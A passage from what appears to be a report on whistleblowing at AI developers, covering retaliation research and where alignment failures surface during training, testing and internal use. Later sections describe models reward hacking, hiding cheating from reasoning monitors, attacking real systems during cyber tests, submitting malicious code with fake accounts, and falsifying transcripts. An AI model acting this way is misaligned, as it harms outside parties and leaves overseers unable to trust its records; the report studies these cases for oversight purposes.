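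Seniority could raise the willingness to speak (s) while lowering recognition (r). Suppose junior staff recognise 80% of the wrongdoing they come across and report half of what they recognise, while senior staff recognise 50% and report 60% of that. In a survey of people who say they have witnessed wrongdoing, senior staff would seem more willing to report it, by 60% to 50%. Yet they would report only 30% of all the wrongdoing they come across, compared with 40% for junior staff.

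Senior people can often correct a problem without reporting it. A manager who finds that her team skipped a test may order them to run it. Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing covers only people who lack that authority, and in a survey she might truthfully tick "I did not report the activity". Managers may therefore report less because they approve of a practice or because they have already ended it, and few surveys distinguish the two.

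### Reporting a superior, a colleague or a friend

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found, to their surprise, that people were more willing to report someone close to them. In their data, "close" could mean a friend or someone nearby in the hierarchy. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) separated these meanings. It pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants, in which researchers randomly varied who the wrongdoer was and asked people how willing they would be to report.

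Participants were more willing to report someone at their own level than a superior (d = 0.34, from seven results) and less willing to report someone they felt close to than someone they didn't feel close to (d = −0.46, from 16 results). Here, d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. A d of 0.34 means that a random participant asked about a peer would be more willing to report than a random participant asked about a superior about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For closeness, the participant asked about someone they were not close to would be more willing about 63% of the time. Both effects are modest, and many people would report a boss or a friend.

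Translating the effects into reporting rates needs some assumptions: that willingness follows a bell curve, that people report when it passes some threshold, and that the effects of rank and friendship simply add up. If half of employees would report a peer they were not close to, the rates would be roughly these:

| Wrongdoer | Share who would report |
|---|---|
| Peer, not a friend | 50% |
| Superior, not a friend | 37% |
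| Peer and friend | 32% |
| Superior and friend | 21% |

Batolas and colleagues name the combination of friendship and rank as a subject for future research, so the bottom row is the least secure.

The results of the seven studies on rank were unusually consistent, differing by no more than chance would produce. Their participants included auditors, account managers and students in the United States, Canada, Malaysia and Indonesia. The results of the friendship studies varied widely. At one extreme, Philippine military cadets were far less willing to report cadets they were close to (d = −1.34). American adults asked about a colleague who exaggerated how well a device detected cancer in children were almost as willing to report a close colleague as a distant one (d = −0.12).

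One of the friendship experiments resembles the situation at an AI developer. Software engineers in China imagined that they knew a project was failing and that the team leader had asked everyone to hide this from senior management. Engineers who were close to the wrongdoer were considerably less willing to report (d = −0.61).

All of these experiments measured intentions, and none examined a witness who outranked the wrongdoer. They therefore don't show whether a director is more willing to report an engineer than an engineer is to report a director, though that seems likely.

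### Why bad news stops on its way up

Fear is the obvious reason for protecting a superior. When the Board asked witnesses in the federal survey how likely they would be to report various kinds of wrongdoer, those with a greater fear of reprisal were less willing to report a supervisor, a more senior manager or a political appointee. Fear made no detectable difference to their willingness to report a co-worker, an employee in another group or a contractor. In Canada, fear of retaliation was the main concern of public servants who did not speak up, according to *The Sound of Silence*, a white paper commissioned by the country's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner (PSIC). The next section covers how often those fears come true and for whom.

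The belief that nothing will be done may deter employees from reporting more than fear does. In a 1983 federal survey that the congressional watchdog GAO later cited, 69% of employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it. Their most common reason, which 53% gave, was that nothing would be done, while 37% cited fear of reprisal. A junior employee has good reason to expect inaction when the wrongdoer is senior. Batolas and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations were less likely to act against powerful wrongdoers, perhaps because the organisations depended on them. An organisation may sometimes act faster against a senior person to avoid a scandal, but an employee deciding whether to report cannot count on that.

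Junior staff can also stay silent because they trust a senior colleague's judgment over their own. In the federal data, doubt about the evidence discouraged reporting more than worry about loyalty did. Evidence about an AI model is often ambiguous, and a misleading answer might be deception, confusion or a fault in the test. If the head of research, who has studied such systems for fifteen years, blames the test, a new evaluator may sincerely conclude that she was wrong. A promise of protection would not change her mind, because she isn't afraid, but a second expert opinion might.

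A concern that a junior employee raises may still not reach an executive. If it has to pass through four managers, and each passes on 80% of the concerns he hears, it has a 41% chance of arriving (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Each manager might honestly decide that one concern in five is too uncertain to raise with his own boss, for much the same reasons that made the evaluator hesitate. The executive then hears fewer than half of the concerns, and may believe that her staff tell her everything.

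### What holds senior staff back

Senior employees avoid several of these obstacles. They know whom to tell, they can get a meeting with that person, and fewer people outrank them. They also attend the meetings where the company decides how to respond to a problem. These advantages, and the publicity a senior defector attracts, help explain why most famous whistleblowers are mid-level staff or executives.

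But people usually have to work their way up to such a position. *Power and Dissent*, Kennedy's doctoral dissertation, contrasts the freedom to disagree that comes with power with the effects of rising to it. Someone who has spent ten years winning her colleagues' trust may also have absorbed their view of what is normal. Commitment to an organisation seems to help reporting only up to a point. Vadera and colleagues describe a survey of 613 management accountants in which those with moderate commitment were the most willing to report wrongdoing. The least committed may not have cared enough to act, and the most committed may have been unwilling to harm the organisation or to think badly of it.

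Senior staff are also more likely to share responsibility for the problems they would report. Suppose a vice-president approved a model's release in March, and in May an evaluator shows him that the safety tests were faulty. To report the problem, he has to disclose that he approved the release. He may also have stronger reasons than the evaluator to believe the release was sound, since he weighed the arguments at the time and found them convincing. He is therefore among the least likely to say that the company should not have released the model, although he is best placed to know why it did.

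If no executive objects to a launch, their silence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when they approved the plan themselves, because most of them would have stayed silent even if something were wrong. An employee may still take it as a sign that well-informed people have looked and found no problems.

### A small research organisation run by its founder

None of this research was done at a small AI laboratory, so the results apply to one only by inference. Such a laboratory might have thirty researchers with few job titles, who eat lunch together and take most technical disputes straight to the founder. This arrangement is close to ideal for reporting a colleague who has cut corners on an evaluation. The witness is reporting a peer and needs no intermediary, and the founder can stop the work the same afternoon.

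If the founder is responsible, the same features make reporting harder. Nobody at the company outranks the founder, so every internal report goes to the founder or to someone who works for the founder. The lack of job titles helps little, since the founder still decides who stays, who gets shares and whose research gets computing time. In a group this small, the founder may also be the witness's friend, which puts the witness in the bottom row of the table, where about 21% would report. Anonymity also gives little protection when only three people could have seen the evidence.

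An AI laboratory with an excellent record of raising problems could still be unprepared for the most serious one, a mistaken decision by its founder to release a model. Staff might report nearly every fault in one another's work, and the founder might sincerely call the culture open, without anyone having tested whether a researcher would challenge such a decision.

A recently hired researcher with no personal tie to the founder may be as likely to object to the founder's decision as a co-founder, even though the co-founder is the only colleague of equal rank. On the rough figures above, a subordinate who is not a friend would report in 37% of cases, and a peer who is also a friend in 32%. The co-founder has probably also approved the decision and is likely to be among the people most committed to the organisation. The comparison holds only if the researcher can reach people with the power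 to overrule the founder, such as an independent majority on the board. If the board consists of the founder, the co-founder and an investor who hopes for a quick launch, she would have to go outside the organisation.

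## What retaliation costs and how it changes reporting

In 2023, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) surveyed 2,845 employees of US companies. *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), the newest US edition of ECI's Global Business Ethics Survey, found that 64% of those who saw misconduct reported it. Of those who reported it, 49% perceived retaliation, down from 66% in 2020.

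Most of this retaliation falls well short of dismissal. In the five most common forms, co-workers ignored or verbally abused the person, or a supervisor ignored them, gave them worse assignments or left them out of decisions. Each form's share was between 21% and 25%. The worldwide retaliation rate was 46% in both 2020 and 2023, according to Jaeger, a compliance journalist. PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey* reports that the rate in an earlier round ranged from 29% in China to 74% in India, so it may depend heavily on what people in each country regard as retaliation.

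The US results group employees by where they work, not by rank. EY's *Global Integrity Report* compares ranks, and found that four in ten board members had faced retaliation for reporting or seen someone else face it, compared with 16% of employees. Directors don't necessarily face more retaliation, because the question combines experiencing it with observing it, and directors hear about far more reports than other staff do.

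### Why the rates differ so much

Samples of people who went to court give much higher figures. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined the lawsuits of 897 employees who had complained internally before suing under the False Claims Act. About 80% alleged some retaliation, and 37% said the company had fired them. Neither the company's response nor the retaliation varied much with the employee's rank. Among 17 employees in the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% lost their jobs, quit under duress or saw their duties change significantly.

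The main reason for the gap is that retaliation makes people more likely to sue, and so to appear in the second kind of sample. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to sue, but one who loses her job has a reason to see a lawyer, who may spot the fraud case. If dismissed employees are 20 times as likely to sue as other people who complained, a dismissal rate of 37% among those who sue implies a rate of only about 3% among everyone who complained. If they are five times as likely, it implies about 10%. Nobody has measured the ratio, but at any plausible value the risk of dismissal is well below 37%.

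People who sue also have a legal interest in alleging retaliation, and their complaints tend to concern more serious matters than the average report to a manager. The surveys are biased the other way because they cover only people who currently have jobs, and so miss anyone who reported, lost their job and is still out of work. For an ordinary internal report, the survey figure of about half is the better guide to the chance of some unpleasantness. For a report that threatens a company's main product, the lawsuits may be a better guide.

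### Health and careers after a report

For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they had identified in 17 federal cases against drug manufacturers. Twenty-two had worked for the company they accused, and 18 of those had first tried to fix the problem internally. Twelve said their superiors dismissed the complaint and told them to do as instructed.

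Eighteen of the 22 insiders described pressure from their company after they complained. Some lost their jobs, or a former employer warned a new employer against hiring them. The company moved others to sales territories where they could not meet their targets, which gave it a pretext to fire them. Four people described inducements, including a promotion and an offer of money to drop the case.

Thirteen of the 26 reported health problems they linked to stress, including shingles, panic attacks and insomnia. Six described divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict, and at least eight suffered devastating financial losses. One lost two houses, his cars and his retirement savings. The cases took nearly five years on average, and by the end only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the pharmaceutical industry. The four outsiders reported no such problems, and none changed jobs.

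All 26 interviewees eventually received money, with a median of $3 million, but most thought the payment small for what they had lost. Even so, 22 felt that their actions were important. The sample contains only people whose cases succeeded, so Kesselheim and colleagues suspect that others fare worse on average. The interviews also lack a comparison group, so it is unclear whether the lawsuits contributed to problems such as divorce and shingles, which some people in their forties and fifties experience anyway.

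Dey and colleagues, who used a comparison group, found milder damage. They matched 86 whistleblowers at public companies with coworkers of similar age and position, then searched public records for both. The whistleblowers were no more likely to divorce, but they ended up in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7 to 9% lower, which the researchers treat as a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. This measure probably misses a good deal, because someone whose pay falls by a third but keeps her house appears to have lost nothing. Public records also don't show depression or anxiety.

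In the same group, the average gap before the next job was 1.1 years, and 52% moved to an equal or better job. Rank mattered more for these outcomes than for the retaliation itself. Rank-and-file staff waited 1.4 years on average, and senior managers had no gap. The paper reports income losses among both rank-and-file staff and middle managers, but *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, the researchers' summary, reports substantial losses only among the rank and file. Only six of the whistleblowers were senior managers. None of them went straight to an equal or better job, and three became self-employed, so the lack of a gap may make their outcomes look better than they were.

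### Whether the cost keeps people quiet

Retaliation may deter reporting even where survey figures show the two rising or falling together. Between 2020 and 2023, retaliation in the United States fell and reporting fell with it. Employees who work on the road, at clients' premises or changing sites, report more of the misconduct they see than any other group (78%) and suffer the most retaliation (74%). More serious misconduct could cause both, since it gives employees more reason to report and managers more reason to retaliate. ECI also finds that people who report to more places suffer more retaliation, but some of them presumably went to a second place because the first had already punished or ignored them.

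To isolate how the harm of dismissal affects reporting, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful without changing the hazards in the workplace. They found that employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after benefits rose. Violations and penalties rose too, so the additional complaints were not simply groundless. The effects were concentrated in firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely.

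This is good evidence that the expected cost of dismissal silences some people with real problems to report. It isn't conclusive, because governments may raise benefits when the economy is weak, and badly run firms may be the ones that cut corners on safety in a downturn. Also, a worker who complains about a dangerous machine is often protecting herself, whereas an AI researcher who reports a deceptive model is mostly protecting strangers. Unemployment benefits replace so little of a well-paid engineer's income that raising them would barely affect whether she reports.

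Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially in US states that forbade employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Because the rule covers both, the fall can't be attributed to whistleblowing alone. Dey and colleagues studied rewards rather than retaliation. They found that after three appeals court decisions made False Claims Act cases more lucrative, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits in the affected courts. The government investigated those cases for longer and a larger share of them settled, which is the opposite of what would happen if the increase came from opportunistic lawsuits.

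All 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers said that money had not motivated them. This may be true, since only six had set out to bring a reward case, but it is also the most flattering answer. The court decisions are more persuasive because they record what people did.

### Fear of punishment and the belief that nothing will happen

In surveys of private companies, fear tends to rank first among the reasons employees don't report misconduct. ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), which covers more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, found that 62% saw at least one personal risk in reporting. Ethisphere (2025), a company that rates corporate ethics programmes, collected over 1.2 million survey responses at 98 companies. Of the employees who would not report misconduct, 59% gave fear of retaliation as a reason, a finding highlighted by the law firm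 Outten & Golden.

Neither figure shows that fear deters reporting more than a sense of futility does. ECI's 62% combines several worries, including losing one's job, retaliation by a supervisor and a reputation as a snitch. Distrust of confidentiality, one of the largest, accounts for only 24%, so any single item, such as "nothing would be done", will look small beside the total.

In both of the federal surveys described earlier, from 1981 and 1983, the belief that reporting would be futile was much more common than fear of retaliation. Federal employees are harder to dismiss than most private ones, so fear probably matters more at a company. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, calls the expectation of inaction the primary deterrent but gives no evidence specific to AI companies.

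Fear of retaliation and doubt that the company will act also strengthen each other's effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose an evaluator would pay $100,000 to have a dangerous fault fixed. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will act on her report and a 5% chance that it will fire her, which would cost her $300,000. The report's expected value to her is $10,000 and its expected cost is $15,000, so she stays silent. She would report the fault if the risk of dismissal were halved or the chance of action doubled. But if she puts the chance of action at 1%, the risk of dismissal would have to fall below about 0.3% before she spoke. Protection from retaliation therefore does little to encourage reports from people who already believe the company won't act.

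### What an engineer at an AI developer could lose

The people who suffered losses in these studies had ordinary incomes, averaging about $75,000 a year in Dey and colleagues' sample. Ganz and Koch put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Their data is self-reported, so people with unusual pay may be over-represented. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years, and someone who leaves early normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested.

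For example, the company might dismiss an engineer who earns that median pay, half in cash and half in equity, when two years of her grant are still unvested. Those shares would be worth $557,000 at the grant-date price. If she were out of work for six months, got no severance pay and then took a job with the same cash salary, her losses over the two years, ignoring tax and legal fees, would be roughly as follows.

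| Her next job | Share price unchanged since the grant | Share price doubled since the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI developer, with the same annual value of equity | $280,000 | $840,000 |
| A job with no equity | $700,000 | $1,250,000 |

In the mildest case, a dismissed employee loses half a year's pay. She loses much more if the share price has risen since she joined, because a new employer will grant her shares at today's price and she can't recover the gain on her unvested ones. Employees who joined before a jump in the company's value and still have years left to vest therefore have the most to lose. Contractors have no such stake, but a company can often get rid of them by not renewing their contracts.

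Losing a large sum doesn't always cause hardship. An engineer who has already sold $3 million of vested shares can afford to lose her job more easily than a sales representative with a mortgage. After a few years at a successful developer, she may be freer to speak than almost any employee in the studies above, provided her vested shares are secure.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that permanently barred them from criticising the company or even mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, indicates that these terms went back to 2017 and that more than 500 people may have signed.

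Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He wanted to keep the right to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. In May he disclosed that the equity at stake, which news outlets estimated at $1.7 to $2 million, was about 85% of his family's net worth. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the clawback provisions, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them.

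OpenAI then told former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. The threat to cancel equity had apparently worked for seven years without the company carrying it out. The ban on mentioning the agreement kept current staff from learning what they would face when they left.

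That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged reports to regulators. Nobody has disclosed whether the commission acted. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which now states that employees may report to government agencies. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. In the January 2026 edition of its AI safety index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating that the company's agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored seven, and Meta and xAI scored zero.

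The companies changed their contracts voluntarily, and other contractual threats remain. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her book about the company. It adds that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that those it dismisses could lose lucrative future payouts. Unlike the exit agreements, which put pressure on people who had left, unvested equity puts pressure on current employees, who can see what the models are doing now. The danger is real, since OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 in a dispute that a later section describes.

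### Visas, reputations and the tracing of leaks

For many employees, the most serious consequence of dismissal is losing the right to stay in the country. Non-citizens make up a large part of the AI workforce in the United States, and Ganz and Koch warn that those whose visas depend on their employer may have to leave before a court hears their retaliation claim. Whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' sample took more than a year on average to find work, and an employee on such a visa who took that long would probably have to leave well before then. This risk is unrelated to rank or access, so it may differ greatly between two evaluators who read the same transcript. If one of them speaks up less, her manager might consider her immigration status before her character.

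A damaged reputation does the most harm when few employers want a person's skills. Twenty of the 22 pharmaceutical insiders left their industry, compared with 35% of the broader sample who changed industry for their next job. A specialist in training very large models may be in a similar position to the pharmaceutical insiders, because she may have only a handful of possible employers, whose senior staff often know one another. A security engineer or a lawyer is less vulnerable because they can work almost anywhere.

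The best-known dissenters have nevertheless done well. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks, seven of them by name and six anonymously. At least five of the seven now work in AI, including two at Anthropic and one who leads a research team at Google DeepMind. But people who expected to find work had less to fear from signing by name. Safety researchers, unlike infrastructure engineers or product managers, can also turn to non-profits and rival developers that may count a public warning in their favour.

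Employees who want to avoid retaliation may report anonymously, but this works only if the company can't work out who they are. In the pharmaceutical cases, the court kept the lawsuits secret at first, but some whistleblowers had already complained internally, which made them the obvious suspects. A software company can also trace a leak from its own records. Suppose 60 people can open a launch memo, the access log shows that 15 did so in the week before a newspaper quoted it, and four of those 15 had also seen a test result mentioned in the article. The company now has four suspects. It can narrow the list further if it gave each recipient a slightly different wording, because any quotation would then identify the copy it came from.

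Employees on small teams with restricted access, such as evaluators working on an unreleased model, see the most, but they are also the easiest to identify as the source of a report because few others have the same access. If the company lets 400 employees read the evaluation transcripts instead of eight, more people have the chance to notice a problem, and each of the original eight is harder to single out.

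## Where alignment failures become visible as a model is built and used

Every stage of building a model produces records other than the transcripts that eight evaluators or 400 employees might read. Most employees see mainly the records from their own stage. The table shows the usual pattern, though companies divide the work differently.

| Stage | Main records | Usual readers | What a failure can look like | An innocent explanation |
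|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Lists of training data, training curves, tests of the unfinished model | Pre-training engineers | Training text that teaches bad habits | A filter missed a few files |
| Reward design and reinforcement learning | Tasks, grading code, reward curves, transcripts of attempts | Reinforcement learning engineers, automated monitors | Rewards rise because the model cheats | The model found a clever shortcut, or the task was broken |
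| Evaluation and red-teaming | Scores, transcripts, testers' notes, network logs | Evaluators, red-teamers, outside evaluators | The model acts against people or systems outside the test | It believed that everything was simulated |
| Internal deployment | Logs of the model's actions, code history, staff complaints | Whoever gave the model the task, automated monitors | A hidden code change or a false record | The instructions were ambiguous |
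| Monitoring and incident response | Alerts, incident tickets, timelines | Security and on-call staff | Repeated alerts from the same test | A false alarm or a software fault |
| Release | Safety recommendations, meeting notes, public safety documents | Leadership, safety advisers, policy and legal staff, then the public | A known problem is missing from the public document | It fell outside the document's scope |

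### Training

Alignment failures are least visible during pre-training, because an unfinished model only continues text and so has little behaviour to observe. Engineers mostly track how well it predicts the next word, and their standard measure is perplexity, which falls as prediction improves. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing it down. Written reasoning, or the chain of thought, is one of the main records staff can use to see why a model did something. A pre-training engineer who improves prediction may therefore leave an evaluator with less reasoning to read a few months later, and neither of them would think of it as an incident.

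In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, rewards the results that look right. Engineers watch the average reward, which rises when the model gets better at the tasks but also when it learns to fool the grader, a problem researchers call reward hacking. A person or an automated system has to read the attempts to tell which is happening, because the reward curve looks the same in both cases.

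In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, a model copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and training rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI also found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about the same over one run, while serious ones, such as those that shared data, had risen sharply. An engineer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

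An engineer who saw one of these attempts at the time could easily have dismissed it. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a project, and OpenAI points out that an efficient shortcut is sometimes what a developer wants. Some tasks also break because of faults in the computing system, and a model that looks for a way around the fault may be doing what a diligent employee would do.

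*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a grading penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to how often the model cheated, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

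An engineer who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have found far fewer of them and might have taken that for progress. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the terms stayed about as common throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. In the passage that Cheng quotes, Google does not say who noticed the mistake or how long that took. The mistake would have been hard to find by reading transcripts because it concerned what the grader could see, so the people best placed to notice it were those who knew how the grader worked.

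Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 study of coding tasks by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that it can reveal reward hacking far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs. In the Hugging Face incident, the models' reasoning also described very openly their attempts to deceive the grader. But OpenAI now expects written reasoning to become less informative as models grow more capable, partly because reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. Its researchers measured this ability and the ability to reason without writing, and they call both imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

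Engineers may eventually have better measurements to report. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. With such a method, an engineer could show her manager that a particular reward is making the model cheat, instead of saying that recent transcripts look worse. She would still have to suspect the trait before she could measure it.

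### Tests before release

Evaluators see a model's behaviour more directly, but usually in an artificial setting and often with safeguards switched off, so almost anything alarming can be blamed on the test conditions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether several models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models access to the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

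In the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this did no real-world harm. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 in which AISI tested Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The security team's discovery did not depend on which transcripts anyone read, whereas an evaluator who read five of those 43 at random would have had a 29% chance of seeing none of the nine and an 88% chance of missing the worst one.

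*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 believed its targets were part of the simulation, which might excuse its attacks. The researchers ran the model in simulated copies of the original test. It often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 showed the problem most strongly. They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

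Claude's behavior was more excusable in the four incidents that Anthropic traced to tests built by one outside partner, because its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents through its own search and disclosed them on 30 July. The fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

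An evaluator who reads such a transcript has to decide whether the problem lies in the model's behavior or in the test's design. In this case, it lay partly in both. Reporting the test fault is easier because she doesn't have to claim that the model did anything wrong. But the engineers may then repair the connection without anyone asking why the model continued despite signs that the targets were real.

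A test can make cheating easier to detect. ExploitGym, the test in the Hugging Face incident, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. A sudden pass on one of those would probably mean either cheating or a breakthrough, so an evaluator would know to read that transcript first. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed while working together on ways to cheat.

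### Use inside the company

Once a company starts using its own model, anyone who gives it work can notice a failure. Suppose an engineer asks it to fix a bug and finds that it has also changed a file she did not mention. The model may have hidden something, or it may have noticed a second bug and fixed that too. She can judge this better than someone who reads the log later, because she knows what she asked for. But she sees only her own tasks, and it is sensible for her to undo a single odd result and carry on.

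The unintended actions Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 occurred during both evaluations and internal use. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

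During the 72 days before Anthropic found the police tip, the message was in a police spam folder and Anthropic had a record of what its model had done. The police had little reason to think that an AI company's model had written the message, and apparently nobody at Anthropic had connected the model's action to a murder inquiry. The published accounts credit the discovery to Anthropic without naming a person or team.

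Developers increasingly use other models to review these logs. OpenAI uses one to monitor its internal coding agents, and AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that it reviews tens of millions of interactions. A flag from such a system is only a reason to investigate. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside software developers, warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

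Even the flagged transcripts can be too many for people to read. An employee who read 200 every working day would need more than 180 years to get through the 9.2 million that Anthropic's widest search flagged for Claude to review. According to Anthropic, that search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The employees who chose what the software looked for and where to set its threshold therefore strongly influenced what anyone else could notice. If they set the threshold too high, their colleagues would see a clean result and have no way to tell it was wrong.

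People can also stop reacting to what they see. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build safeguards, but complains that "we have become numb" to models that break instructions to finish a task. This is a commentator's impression of outside opinion, but an engineer who sees a dozen minor violations a week could easily become numb too. In the four-step formula, her exposure would be high, but her chance of recognising a serious case would fall.

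### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before the company realised that its models had attacked anyone. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it raised an alarm |
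| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of a shared software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
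| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face, stopped the tests and went public on 21 July |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting and 23 days after the June alert. Hugging Face had detected the break-in independently and announced it before the alert that led OpenAI to make that link.

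Each early sign had an ordinary explanation, because a test of hacking ability can be expected to trigger alerts and services fail for many reasons. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Its on-call responders had identified the board eight days before the outage investigation, and another team had seen one in May. In the formula's terms, this was mostly a failure of connection, because the information did not reach those leaders. The on-call staff may also have underestimated what they had found.

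OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, the responders had already worked out that the activity was real, so under this rule they would probably have had to pause the run if the system had rated the alert as severe.

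OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation, after previously focusing mainly on internal coding. It estimates that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the behaviour it now says the system would catch.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

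The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may describe different records, but an employee who relies on a transcript should know that the model may have altered it.

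METR does not say who at OpenAI noticed the attack, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside the agreed scope. The investigators had unusually good evidence of what the models did, but they were not there to judge how managers had handled the warnings. Most of the dates in the table were also outside their scope or their data. The period they examined officially began on 26 June, but almost all their transcripts were from 7 July or later.

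### Release decisions and public documents

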